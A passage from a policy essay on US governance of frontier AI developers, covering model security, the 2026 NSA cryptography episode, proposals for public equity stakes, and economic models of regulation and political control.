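Some of the people most worried about AI reject his project on safety grounds. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a national project with continued private development under light regulation. They judged that a national project would cut the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models. It would raise the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high, and leave the risk of losing control of the AI high. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher want the ability to halt development internationally instead, but their comparison is useful because it separates the risk a secure project would reduce from the risks it would increase.

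### Copying without stealing

In September 2026 three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. A company distils a model by sending it large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Because a company can do this as an ordinary customer, without a break-in, Level 5 protection for the weights does little to stop it.

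Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up so far, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The advisory shows what the state can add. Each American company sees only its own customers, so a distiller that spreads its questions across several companies may look unremarkable to each. An agency that collects the companies' reports can see the pattern, warn everyone and apply diplomatic pressure afterwards. To do this, it needs the companies' data but no say over their products.

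### The cryptography episode

The hardest test of cooperation was over encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces it to private talks that began in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

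The administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which the companies would leave such research to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and finish it. That fear follows directly from the companies' position on RAND's scale, because a discovery that could expose other people's secrets is more dangerous in a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can break into.

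On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also resist quantum computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other technology companies backed the call, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The technical head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery and said there was no immediate danger.

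In a joint reply on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. AFP took this as a sign that the research was continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

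The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer work with security agencies and accepts that researchers may need to hold back a discovery while others repair the damage. She does not accept slowing discovery itself, because people trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

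Her objection is strongest against a long pause. A short one could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to replace weak systems and the companies' security was too poor to keep the results from a foreign service. The NSA's reported request to confine the work to small teams would have served that purpose with less disruption than a pause. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends largely on how far behind the adversaries are, which the public has no way to know.

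Secrecy also had a downside. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so every month spent on old encryption methods adds to what they may eventually decrypt. After the warning, the internet company Cloudflare moved its deadline for replacing the old methods from 2029 to 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic brought theirs forward by several years. An earlier warning might have started that work sooner, but it might also have shown foreign codebreakers where to look. The companies had not expected the NSA to go public so quickly.

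In this case the companies made the discovery, the agency judged its importance, and neither side is known to have used a legal order. But VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, "like a secret regulatory regime".

### One target or several

A central project could reduce the risk of theft, although critics say it would put everything in one place for a spy to find. If four developers each run a 10 per cent risk of a serious breach in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A thief who wants any frontier model needs to breach only the least secure of the four. One project with the same defences would face a 10 per cent risk, and could afford to improve them.

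The risk of sabotage favours several developers over one. An attacker could stop the country's frontier research by disabling a single project, but would have to disable all four independent developers to do the same today. A single project would also gather every company's know-how in one place, where one disloyal employee could learn far more than at any current developer. Foreign intelligence services would try harder to get in too, so the 10 per cent figure would rise. Theft alone gives some reason to concentrate the work, but sabotage and insiders weaken the case.

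Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can catch mistakes. In November 2026, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its separate findings about lattice cryptography, a family of post-quantum methods. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, recounts that an independent review group then published its assessment as Anthropic released the work, and found no practical break in the standards in use. Nobody outside a small group can review the undisclosed weaknesses in this way.

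The same problem affects model testing. The administration has kept its testing framework confidential, and neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House reportedly asked both companies in September to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The British institute has more money for testing than CAISI, so this would delay testing by one of the few bodies able to notice what the Americans had missed.

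Partnership with the state can meet many of the security needs cited in favour of state control. The state can share intelligence, vet staff, help to pay for defences and run classified tests while the companies keep control of their products. Stix and colleagues suggest a trade in which developers tell the government about the models they use internally and receive energy and better protection in return. This trade is least reliable with developers that have something to hide, because they gain the most by declining. Congress could address this by requiring developers whose models exceed a stated capability to meet a published security standard and undergo a common set of tests. It would also have to fund the testers properly, because CAISI, with $10 million a year, depends heavily on what the companies choose to show it.

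## Should the public own part of the developers?

The government can lease land to developers, test their models and help guard their secrets without owning shares in them. Supporters of public ownership are mostly concerned with money. They want the public to hold shares in case AI makes a few companies extremely valuable while people lose their jobs.

### Why the public might be owed a share

Developers trained their models on books, songs, videos and online conversations that other people produced, mostly without paying for them. The federal government helped too. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, and the Energy Department now leases land for data centres. In a June 2026 statement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office concluded that "when a public resource generates wealth,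 the public should share in that wealth."

That is a fair reason for the companies to pay something back, but not necessarily in shares. Public research helped build most modern industries, and governments normally collect their return through taxes. The argument also does not easily justify a fund that pays only Americans, because much of the training material came from abroad.

The better argument for public ownership is that it would insure people against losing wages to AI, since the shares would be worth most if AI companies had taken over much of the work that people now do. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines create more of the value in an economy, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's Amodei warned of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality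 setting".

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, saw no evidence as of July 2026 that AI had caused widespread disruption to the labour market, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). This is a good reason not to begin large income payments yet, but a weaker reason to delay buying shares, because a fund that waited for job losses would have to buy at prices that already reflected them.

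### Five proposals

OpenAI published its version in April 2026. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) suggested a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. The fund could hold shares in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). Government and the companies would work out together how to provide the initial money. OpenAI's paper presented its ideas as a starting point for discussion, and it did not give the fund's size or settle who would vote its shares.

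In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives had suggested that each leading American AI company give 5 per cent of its shares to a public fund. Ziady (2026) adds in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that the plan might need an act of Congress and that it was unclear whether other companies supported it. Altman had first raised the idea with President Trump in 2025. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks.

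Sanders's bill would give the government half of every company with at least $200 million of annual AI sales, through a one-time tax payable in shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the government, halving each existing owner's stake. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a list that Congress provides, with no more than four members from one party. The commissioners would vote the shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

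Trump has endorsed the general idea without choosing a design. In June he spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", as quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The discussions concerned voluntary transfers, while Sanders would make them compulsory.

Amodei prefers taxes. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would fund long-term income support by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion page to his essay, allows for sovereign wealth funds and shared equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. With unemployment at around 5 per cent, the company would instead open existing investment accounts to more people and allow the accounts to hold stakes in AI companies.

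| Proposal | Public share | Votes | Use of returns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | Not stated | Not stated | Payments to citizens | Still a discussion paper |
| Altman | 5 per cent of each leading developer | No board seats | A fund modelled on Alaska's | No agreement announced |
| Sanders | 50 per cent of companies above the sales threshold | Half the votes, with board seats | Payments to citizens, health care, education and housing | In committee |
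| Trump | Not stated | Not stated | A public benefit, otherwise undefined | No stake in a frontier developer announced |
| Amodei | None at first | None | Income support if job losses are large and lasting | A company proposal |

Sanders was the only sponsor of his bill in mid-August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a new version would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

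Trump's plan also has no institution to carry it out. In February 2025 he ordered officials to design a national sovereign wealth fund within 90 days, but 16 months later the fund still existed only on paper, according to Better Than Random's *Wind of change* (2026).

### What each person would receive

The smaller proposals would pay out modest sums. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round and at $1.25 trillion by investors who bought in that autumn. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would give each of the roughly 343 million US residents the following amounts.

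| Holding | Value | Per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $124 | $5 |
| 5 per cent at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $182 | $7 |
| 50 per cent at $852 billion | $426 billion | $1,242 | $50 |
| 50 per cent at $1.25 trillion | $625 billion | $1,822 | $73 |

*'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from Trump's prediction about what public stakes would do for Americans. At OpenAI's autumn value, the 5 per cent stake would pay each person about $7 a year, which would not make anyone rich. Even if the company grew to ten times that value, the stake would pay each person about $73 a year.

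Sanders promises more than $1,000 a year, which follows from his office's valuation of the fund at $7 trillion, since 5 per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per resident. But a half share worth $7 trillion implies companies worth $14 trillion, far more than the independent frontier developers are worth. In June investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion and Anthropic at more than $900 billion, and expected SpaceX, which owns xAI, to list at well over $1 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Half of all three is roughly $1.4 trillion. Most of the promised payment would therefore have to come from other businesses that the bill covers, such as data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics.

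A harder problem is that Sanders's fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on company dividends. For the fund to receive 5 per cent of the value of its half each year, each company would have to pay out 5 per cent of its entire value. For OpenAI in March, that would have meant $42.6 billion a year, when the company was losing money on annualised revenue of a little over $25 billion. xAI lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Until they are, the fund would have little to distribute.

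The tax would also make raising money more expensive. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) explains that, under the bill, the government would be owed half of any additional shares, including those a company gives its staff. A developer that sold a million new shares to investors would have to issue another million to the fund for nothing. This would affect developers that raise tens of billions of dollars at a time more than mature companies that pay for growth from profits.

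### What Alaska did differently

Altman's and Sanders's plans both use the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. Alaska invests part of its oil income in a broad portfolio. The fund has more than $89 billion and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

The success of Alaska's fund depends on having a lot of money for very few people. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, so the fund holds about $120,000 for each. Altman's 5 per cent of OpenAI would come to $182 a head, and even Sanders's $7 trillion would come to only about $20,000.

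Alaska acquired its wealth by charging for oil from land it owned and investing the proceeds elsewhere, not by taking shares in oil companies. It can sell its holdings, and its dividend doesn't depend on any single company. A federal fund financed by taxes on AI profits and invested in a wide range of assets would resemble Alaska's more closely than one filled with developers' shares.

### Intel, MP Materials and US Steel

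Washington has meanwhile become a shareholder elsewhere. By late 2026 it had agreed to take stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* shows that 22 of these stakes had only been announced, so the CBS headline is premature in describing all 41 as owned.

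The largest of these stakes is in Intel. In August 2025, days after Trump called for its chief executive to resign, the company agreed to give the government a stake of almost 10 per cent for $8.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) breaks that down into $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a defence programme. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy more shares at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel gives up control of its chip-making business.

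Taxpayers have done well so far. The stake rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion by October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The later figure is close to the value of 5 per cent of OpenAI in March, and the government paid for the stake mostly with money it would otherwise have given away as grants. But one successful investment does not show that officials choose well, and Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations complains of "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Nobody has yet arranged for citizens to receive any of the gain.

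MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them, has a closer relationship with the state. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which can be converted into ordinary shares, and took a ten-year warrant. It also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's products and buyers for the magnets from a planned factory. The Pentagon therefore owns part of MP Materials and helps determine its income. This may be justified where China dominates supply and private buyers will not pay for an alternative, but frontier AI has several American suppliers.

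The US government received a golden share in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block a sale to a foreign buyer, but it would not distribute the profits to the public.

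### When the regulator owns shares

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told a reporter that under Sanders's bill the technology billionaires would keep control and "the government will now have a conflict of interest" (quoted in Boulard, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*). He overstates the billionaires' control, because a holder of half the votes can block a great deal. He is right about the conflict of interest, because federal officials already buy AI models, test them and sometimes delay their release. The size of that conflict depends on the size of the stake.

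Suppose OpenAI offers the government a service for $100 million, of which $20 million is profit, and a rival offers an equally good one for $95 million. With a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, the government would recover $1 million of the profit, so the rival would still be cheaper. With a 50 per cent stake, it would recover $10 million, and OpenAI's offer would cost the Treasury less.

Even a small stake can matter because government decisions can move the share price. If investors took the contract as a sign of official favour and OpenAI's value rose by 1 per cent from $1.25 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would gain $625 million. If a safety decision delayed a new model and cut the company's value by 4 per cent, the government would lose $2.5 billion on a 5 per cent stake and $25 billion on a half share. Officials would not lose this money personally, but they would have to explain the loss.

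Equal stakes in every developer, as both Altman and Sanders propose, would remove much of the government's reason to favour one company over another, but not its reason to go easy on all of them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a shareholding government profits from helping the companies grow, and citizens who received an AI dividend would have the same interest.

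A Senate committee wants to extend the practice through a defence bill that would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries until 2037. But in its own report, the committee mentions a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" when explaining why the officials involved need clearer ethics rules.

When a company voluntarily gives the government shares, its rivals also cannot tell whether the gift has won the company any favours, and they may feel obliged to match it. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and days later the press reported that the company was considering giving the government shares. Altman had raised the idea a year earlier, so the company was not simply responding to that request. Chivers (2026) notes in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that the gift could still improve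 the company's relations with the administration. If Congress wants shares, it should set the same terms for every developer by law.

A stake would also give the government a reason to rescue a failing company, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* argues. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could always use other money. In October 2026 House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI firms, and Senator Adam Schiff planned one of his own. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) notes that the House resolution would have no legal force. A promise not to rescue a company would be harder to keep if its collapse cut every voter's dividend.

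### Could better terms remove the conflict?

Non-voting shares would stop officials from using shareholder votes to direct a company, but the government would still gain or lose with the share price, and officials could still influence the company in other ways. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. The administration had no shares in Nvidia at the time. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that Trump then said it was probably not too late for the government to take a stake.

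Warrants limit what the public can lose. If the government held a warrant for 5 per cent of OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation and the company grew to $3 trillion, the warrant would be worth about $87.5 billion. If OpenAI shrank to $500 billion, the government would not use it. This arrangement suits an investor but not a safety regulator, because the holder profits from a large success and loses no more from a severe failure than from a mild one.

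An independent fund could keep shareholders and regulators somewhat separate. Sanders's commission would be only partly independent, because the president would nominate its members and they would be instructed to influence the companies. Sanders said the commissioners could try to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. Anyone who wants that power can pursue it more directly through legislation, as he did in September with a bill to ban superintelligence and require federal approval for advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes that bill as also unlikely to pass.

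A better fund would have no say in how the companies are run and would gradually sell its AI shares to buy a wide range of assets. Each sale would reduce the conflict, but the public would still be exposed to AI, because AI-related companies already make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

Taxes create the least conflict of interest. A 5 per cent stake entitles its owner to 5 per cent of profits after tax. With federal corporate tax at 21 per cent, Congress could collect the same amount by raising a developer's rate to about 25 per cent, without a commission, a valuation or a board seat. The tax has to be general, however. Since January 2026 the government has taken a cut, estimated at 15 to 20 per cent, of the proceeds from certain AI chips sold to China. Because each sale also needs a licence, the Treasury earns money when officials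 approve exports they are supposed to examine for security risks.

A profits tax raises almost nothing from a company that is worth $1 trillion and still loses money, and a later Congress can repeal it before the profits arrive. If lawmakers want to secure a public stake earlier, they could take a small one-off payment in non-voting shares from every large developer and require an independent fund to sell them on a fixed schedule. That would be easier with Anthropic, whose shares were trading by late November, than with OpenAI, which has delayed its listing.

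## How does political control slow or distort a company?

A small public stake in non-voting shares would leave managers in charge of a developer, but libertarian critics doubt that the stake would stay small. They expect a government that shares a company's profits to start steering it, making the company slower and more eager to please officials.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute considers outright government ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" versions of the same mistake. He argues that markets show what works by letting many firms try ideas and fail, whereas officials with a stake in AI would have to choose which firms, techniques and uses to support. Companies would then compete for the officials' goodwill. He also fears for free speech, because an official who can hurt an AI company can influence the answers people get from its models. Among his examples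 is Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer would address the public's worries with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* objects to one government acting at once as military partner, subsidiser, regulator, customer, shareholder and dispenser of favours. It concludes that government "participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction."

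Both essays are polemics, and neither explains in much detail how political control damages a company. Economists have modelled this in several ways since the 1960s, and their models support some of the critics' fears better than others.

### A profit cap that punishes efficiency

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, asked how a monopoly would respond to rate-of-return regulation, and applied their answer to the American telephone and telegraph industry. Their model needs a few symbols:

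- K is the capital a company uses, such as chips and buildings, and L is the labour it employs.
- F is the output it can make from K and L, and R is its revenue from selling that output.
- w is the yearly cost of a unit of labour, and r is the yearly return that investors require on each dollar of capital.
- s is the return that the regulator permits. (Kahn's formula for a utility's revenue used r for this permitted rate.)

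Regulators usually set s somewhat above r, because they cannot measure r exactly and a company that earns less than r cannot raise money. The company's profit is R − wL − rK, and the regulator requires that R − wL be no more than sK. To find the most profitable choice under this cap, economists attach a price to it, written λ. This is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it keep one dollar more than the cap allows. Where the cap bites, λ lies between 0 and 1. The company then maximises

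R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

At the best choice, a little more labour or capital makes no difference to this total. For labour, that means R_L = w, where R_L is the revenue from one more unit of labour. For capital, it means (1 − λ)R_K = r − λs, where R_K is the revenue from one more unit of capital. The capital condition rearranges to

R_K = r − [λ/(1 − λ)](s − r)

Extra capital and extra labour both earn revenue by adding output, so R_K/R_L equals F_K/F_L, the ratio of the output that each adds. Dividing the capital condition by the labour condition gives

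F_K/F_L = r/w − [λ/(1 − λ)](s − r)/w

A company that minimises its costs stops adding capital when F_K/F_L falls to r/w, because a dollar spent on either input then adds the same output. The regulated company keeps adding capital past that point. With r at 8 per cent, s at 10 per cent and λ at one half, it behaves as if capital cost 6 per cent. Suppose it could avoid buying $1 billion of chips by hiring engineers for $70 million a year. Hiring them would be cheaper, because capital for the chips costs $80 million a year. But the company treats that capital as if it cost only $60 million a year, so it buys the chips.

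A regulated developer with a $100 billion computing base would have more at stake. It could earn $10 billion a year on the base and would owe investors $8 billion, leaving $2 billion of excess profit. If its researchers then found an algorithm that did the same work with half the chips, the base would fall to $50 billion and the excess profit to $1 billion. The discovery would save $4 billion a year in capital costs, but shareholders would be $1 billion a year worse off. An unregulated company would keep the $4 billion until its rivals caught up.

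Lowering s towards r makes the distortion worse, because λ rises towards 1 at the same time. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, lists the belief that this would cure the distortion among the common misunderstandings of the theory. When s equals r, the company earns the same whatever it does and has no reason to control its costs. Audits of investment projects help more. So do delays between price reviews, which let a company keep what it saves until the next one.

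Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company has an incentive to expand into other regulated markets, even at a loss. The extra assets there raise the total profit it is allowed to earn, so it can drive out rivals with lower costs.

Evidence from utilities suggests that the distortion exists but is fairly small. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) studied four decades of price decisions for American electricity and gas companies. When the permitted return on shareholders' money rose by one percentage point relative to its true cost, a company's capital rose by 3 to 4 per cent. Excess returns cost consumers about $7 billion a year on average. Most of that came from the overgenerous return itself, and a modest part came from unnecessary equipment.

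The theory fits today's developers poorly. Averch and Johnson assumed a monopoly, but a developer that padded its computing base would have to charge more than its three or so rivals. A profit cap also has no effect on a company with no profit, because λ is then zero, the last term of the formula disappears and the company chooses its inputs efficiently. A developer that learns to train a model with half the chips usually trains a bigger model on the spare chips, so its base would not shrink while the industry was growing. Cloud computing is closer to what Averch and Johnson described. Their result is a good reason not to regulate developers' profits in this way, but it has no bearing on safety tests or release rules.

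### Why regulators side with the companies

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also examined why commissions had approved such generous returns. One reason is that a utility can choose when to request a new decision, and it waits longer when the old return suits it. As a result, permitted returns rise quickly when the cost of capital goes up and come down slowly when it falls. Commissions are also short of money and financial expertise, and they often approve a round number even though a fraction of a percentage point is worth millions of dollars. Commissions tended to set lower returns in fully litigated cases, although that is only a correlation.

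Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Corruption or officials' hopes for jobs in the industry can cause it, but Kahn explained how it can happen without either. A commission that must answer for the quality of a service depends on the existing companies to provide it, so it comes "to identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". Thierer recounts that when President Carter later put Kahn in charge of airline regulation, Kahn concluded that only abolishing the agency would help passengers.

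AI would be especially prone to this kind of capture. The government's small testing centre already depends on the developers for much of what it knows. A regulator with orders to keep America ahead of China would also find it hard to punish one of the three companies doing most of the work. It could easily see a new entrant as a distraction, or as one more company to monitor.

But capture and politicisation are different dangers, which Thierer treats as one. A captured regulator serves the companies it oversees, while a politicised one makes them do what officials want. Established developers might welcome capture. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains that OpenAI is helping to design policies the institute opposes, which looks more like seeking a comfortable arrangement than resisting political control. Capture and politicisation can still happen in the same office if the official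 and the company each have something to trade.

### The politician's side of the bargain

In their 1994 paper *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny modelled why state-owned companies were inefficient in many countries even though politicians and voters knew it. They argued that politicians traded efficiency for votes by making the companies hire supporters, pay high wages and build in friendly regions.

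In the model, a politician wants a company to employ J people whom it does not need, at a wage of w each. (They wrote L for these workers.) The jobs are worth B(J) to the politician in political support. The Treasury can pay the company a net subsidy T, for which the politician pays a political price C(T), such as a quarrel with the finance ministry. That price is generally lower than T, because the money is the public's. The company may also pay the politician a bribe, b. The company earns π before it hires the extra workers, and its managers and private shareholders own a fraction a of its cash flow. The two sides then gain

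Politician: B(J) − C(T) + b

Company's private side: aπ + T − wJ − b

Unneeded jobs can represent any favour that costs the company money. For an AI developer, the favour might be a data centre in a marginal district, a cheap service for a particular group or a model that avoids embarrassing the government.

The outcome depends on who decides whether to grant the favour. If managers decide, the politician has to buy it. Suppose the favour would cost the company $300 million and be worth $500 million to the politician. If the politician gives the company a $400 million subsidy from taxpayers, at a political loss equivalent to $100 million, the company ends up $100 million better off and the politician $400 million better off. No bribe is needed, and the company remains entirely private. This is the simplest form of Thierer's competition for official goodwill. For developers, the subsidy might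 be land, electricity or a government contract.

When a politician controls a company's decisions, the company can lose everything it earns. The politician keeps asking for favours until the private owners have no profit left, and needs less subsidy because the company's profits pay for the favours. Shleifer and Vishny find that a private company under political control can therefore end up more distorted than a state-owned one. If private shareholders own all of a company that earns $10 billion, the politician can take $10 billion of favours without asking the Treasury for money. If the state owns 90 per cent, only $1 billion of the profit is private, and Treasury officials would object to favours that used up the rest. Politicians who keep control therefore prefer to leave the profits in private hands.

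That is close to a description of a politicised utility, and it gives the critics' case its best theoretical support. But the model also weakens the claim that sharing profits must lead to control. When managers keep control and bribes are impossible, who owns the profits makes no difference in the model. The managers receive their share of π whether or not they agree to a deal, so the two sides bargain over the same favours and subsidies however the shares are split. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's claim that control follows "inevitably" therefore depends on a further step, in which the government turns its shares into power over decisions. Washington has other sources of such power, as the developers' customer and as the gatekeeper for some of their releases. The Institute's worry about one government in many roles is therefore better supported than its worry about profit-sharing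 alone.

A company's finances also affect how easily politicians can influence it. Shleifer and Vishny add a "decency" constraint, which makes it awkward for politicians to subsidise a firm that is already doing well. Under this constraint, profitable private firms become more efficient, while unprofitable ones keep trading favours for subsidies. By this reasoning, Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent, should be harder to draw into such a bargain than a start-up that has to raise tens of billions of dollars a year.

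Shleifer and Vishny's model leaves out any public benefit from political control. It treats the politician's gain as worthless to society, because votes won by one politician are votes lost by another. That assumption is reasonable for surplus jobs in a steelworks, but wrong when an official delays an AI model that would have helped criminals attack hospitals. Officials can use the same power to win votes or to prevent harm, so the model is an argument against letting them use it without publishing their reasons. It doesn't settle whether they should have that power.

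### The expectation of rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint to describe state firms in socialist economies. These firms rarely went bankrupt, however much money they lost, and their managers planned accordingly. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) observe in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* that economists now find the same problem in market economies. The difficulty is that a sensible funder can find it worthwhile to rescue a project that should never have started.

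Maskin and Xu (2001) explain this in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* with a simple model by Mathias Dewatripont and Maskin. Projects are either fast or slow, and only the manager knows which when asking for money. In an illustrative example, each stage costs $10 billion. A fast project finishes in one stage and makes a profit. A slow one needs two stages, costing $20 billion, and returns $15 billion after supervision costs, so it loses $5 billion. The manager benefits personally from finishing a project, for example in reputation, and is worse off if the funder abandons it halfway.

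After the first stage, the funder learns that the project is slow. Stopping now would lose the $10 billion already spent. Another $10 billion would bring back $15 billion and cut the total loss to $5 billion, so the funder pays. The manager expects this and proposes the slow project from the start. A manager who expected the funder to refuse would not propose it, because an unfinished project leaves the manager worse off than no project.

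Splitting the money between funders can make a refusal to lend more believable. If the original funder has no more to lend, the manager must find a new one, who will want a share of the return. The original funder then gains less from supervising the work. If its weaker supervision cut the expected return from $15 billion to $9 billion, nobody would put in another $10 billion, so the manager would not start. A government is badly placed to refuse because it has more money than any lender. Maskin and Xu show that it has an even stronger reason to continue if it cares about jobs as well as profit. A wish to stay ahead of China would presumably have the same effect.

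Qian and Xu (1998) argue in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* that officials who cannot count on cutting off funding for bad projects later rely on bureaucratic approval in advance. This delays innovation and rejects some ideas that would have worked. State money can therefore slow a company even when officials are careful. The delay could hold back AI research, because researchers often learn whether an idea works only by trying it, and small training runs let them fail cheaply.

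The developers of 2026 have harder budgets than a state firm, because they have many private funders and the Trump administration has said it will not bail them out. Their budgets may still be softer than they look, because in Maskin and Xu's model soft budgets result from concentrated finance, which can come from private funders as well as the state. Nvidia, which guaranteed OpenAI's Ohio lease, could end up preferring to pay again rather than write off its first payment. But it capped the guarantee and would be spending its own shareholders' money.

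### Qualities that a contract cannot specify

State control has little to recommend it in any of these models. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) is more even-handed and identifies conditions under which public ownership works better. It examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor, with prisons as the main example. A prison contract can state the number of beds, but it cannot describe every way in which a contractor might save money by hiring worse guards.

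Whoever runs the service can put effort into cutting costs, e, or into improving quality, i. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the contract is too vague to forbid it. Better ideas add β(i) to quality, after their own costs. The ideal amounts of effort satisfy

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

where c′(e), for example, is the saving from one more unit of effort, and each unit of effort costs one. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and so weighs the saving but ignores the lost quality. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and the two split the gain evenly. The private owner's choices therefore satisfy c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

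A public manager needs permission for every change and must share the gain from each. The government can also replace the manager and keep using part of the idea. If a fraction h of an idea's value depends on the manager staying, the manager receives h/2 of any net gain. The table shows what each decision-maker receives or loses per dollar at stake, assuming h is one half for the public manager.

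| Decision-maker | Per dollar of cost saved | Per dollar of quality lost | Per dollar of quality added |
|---|---|---|---|
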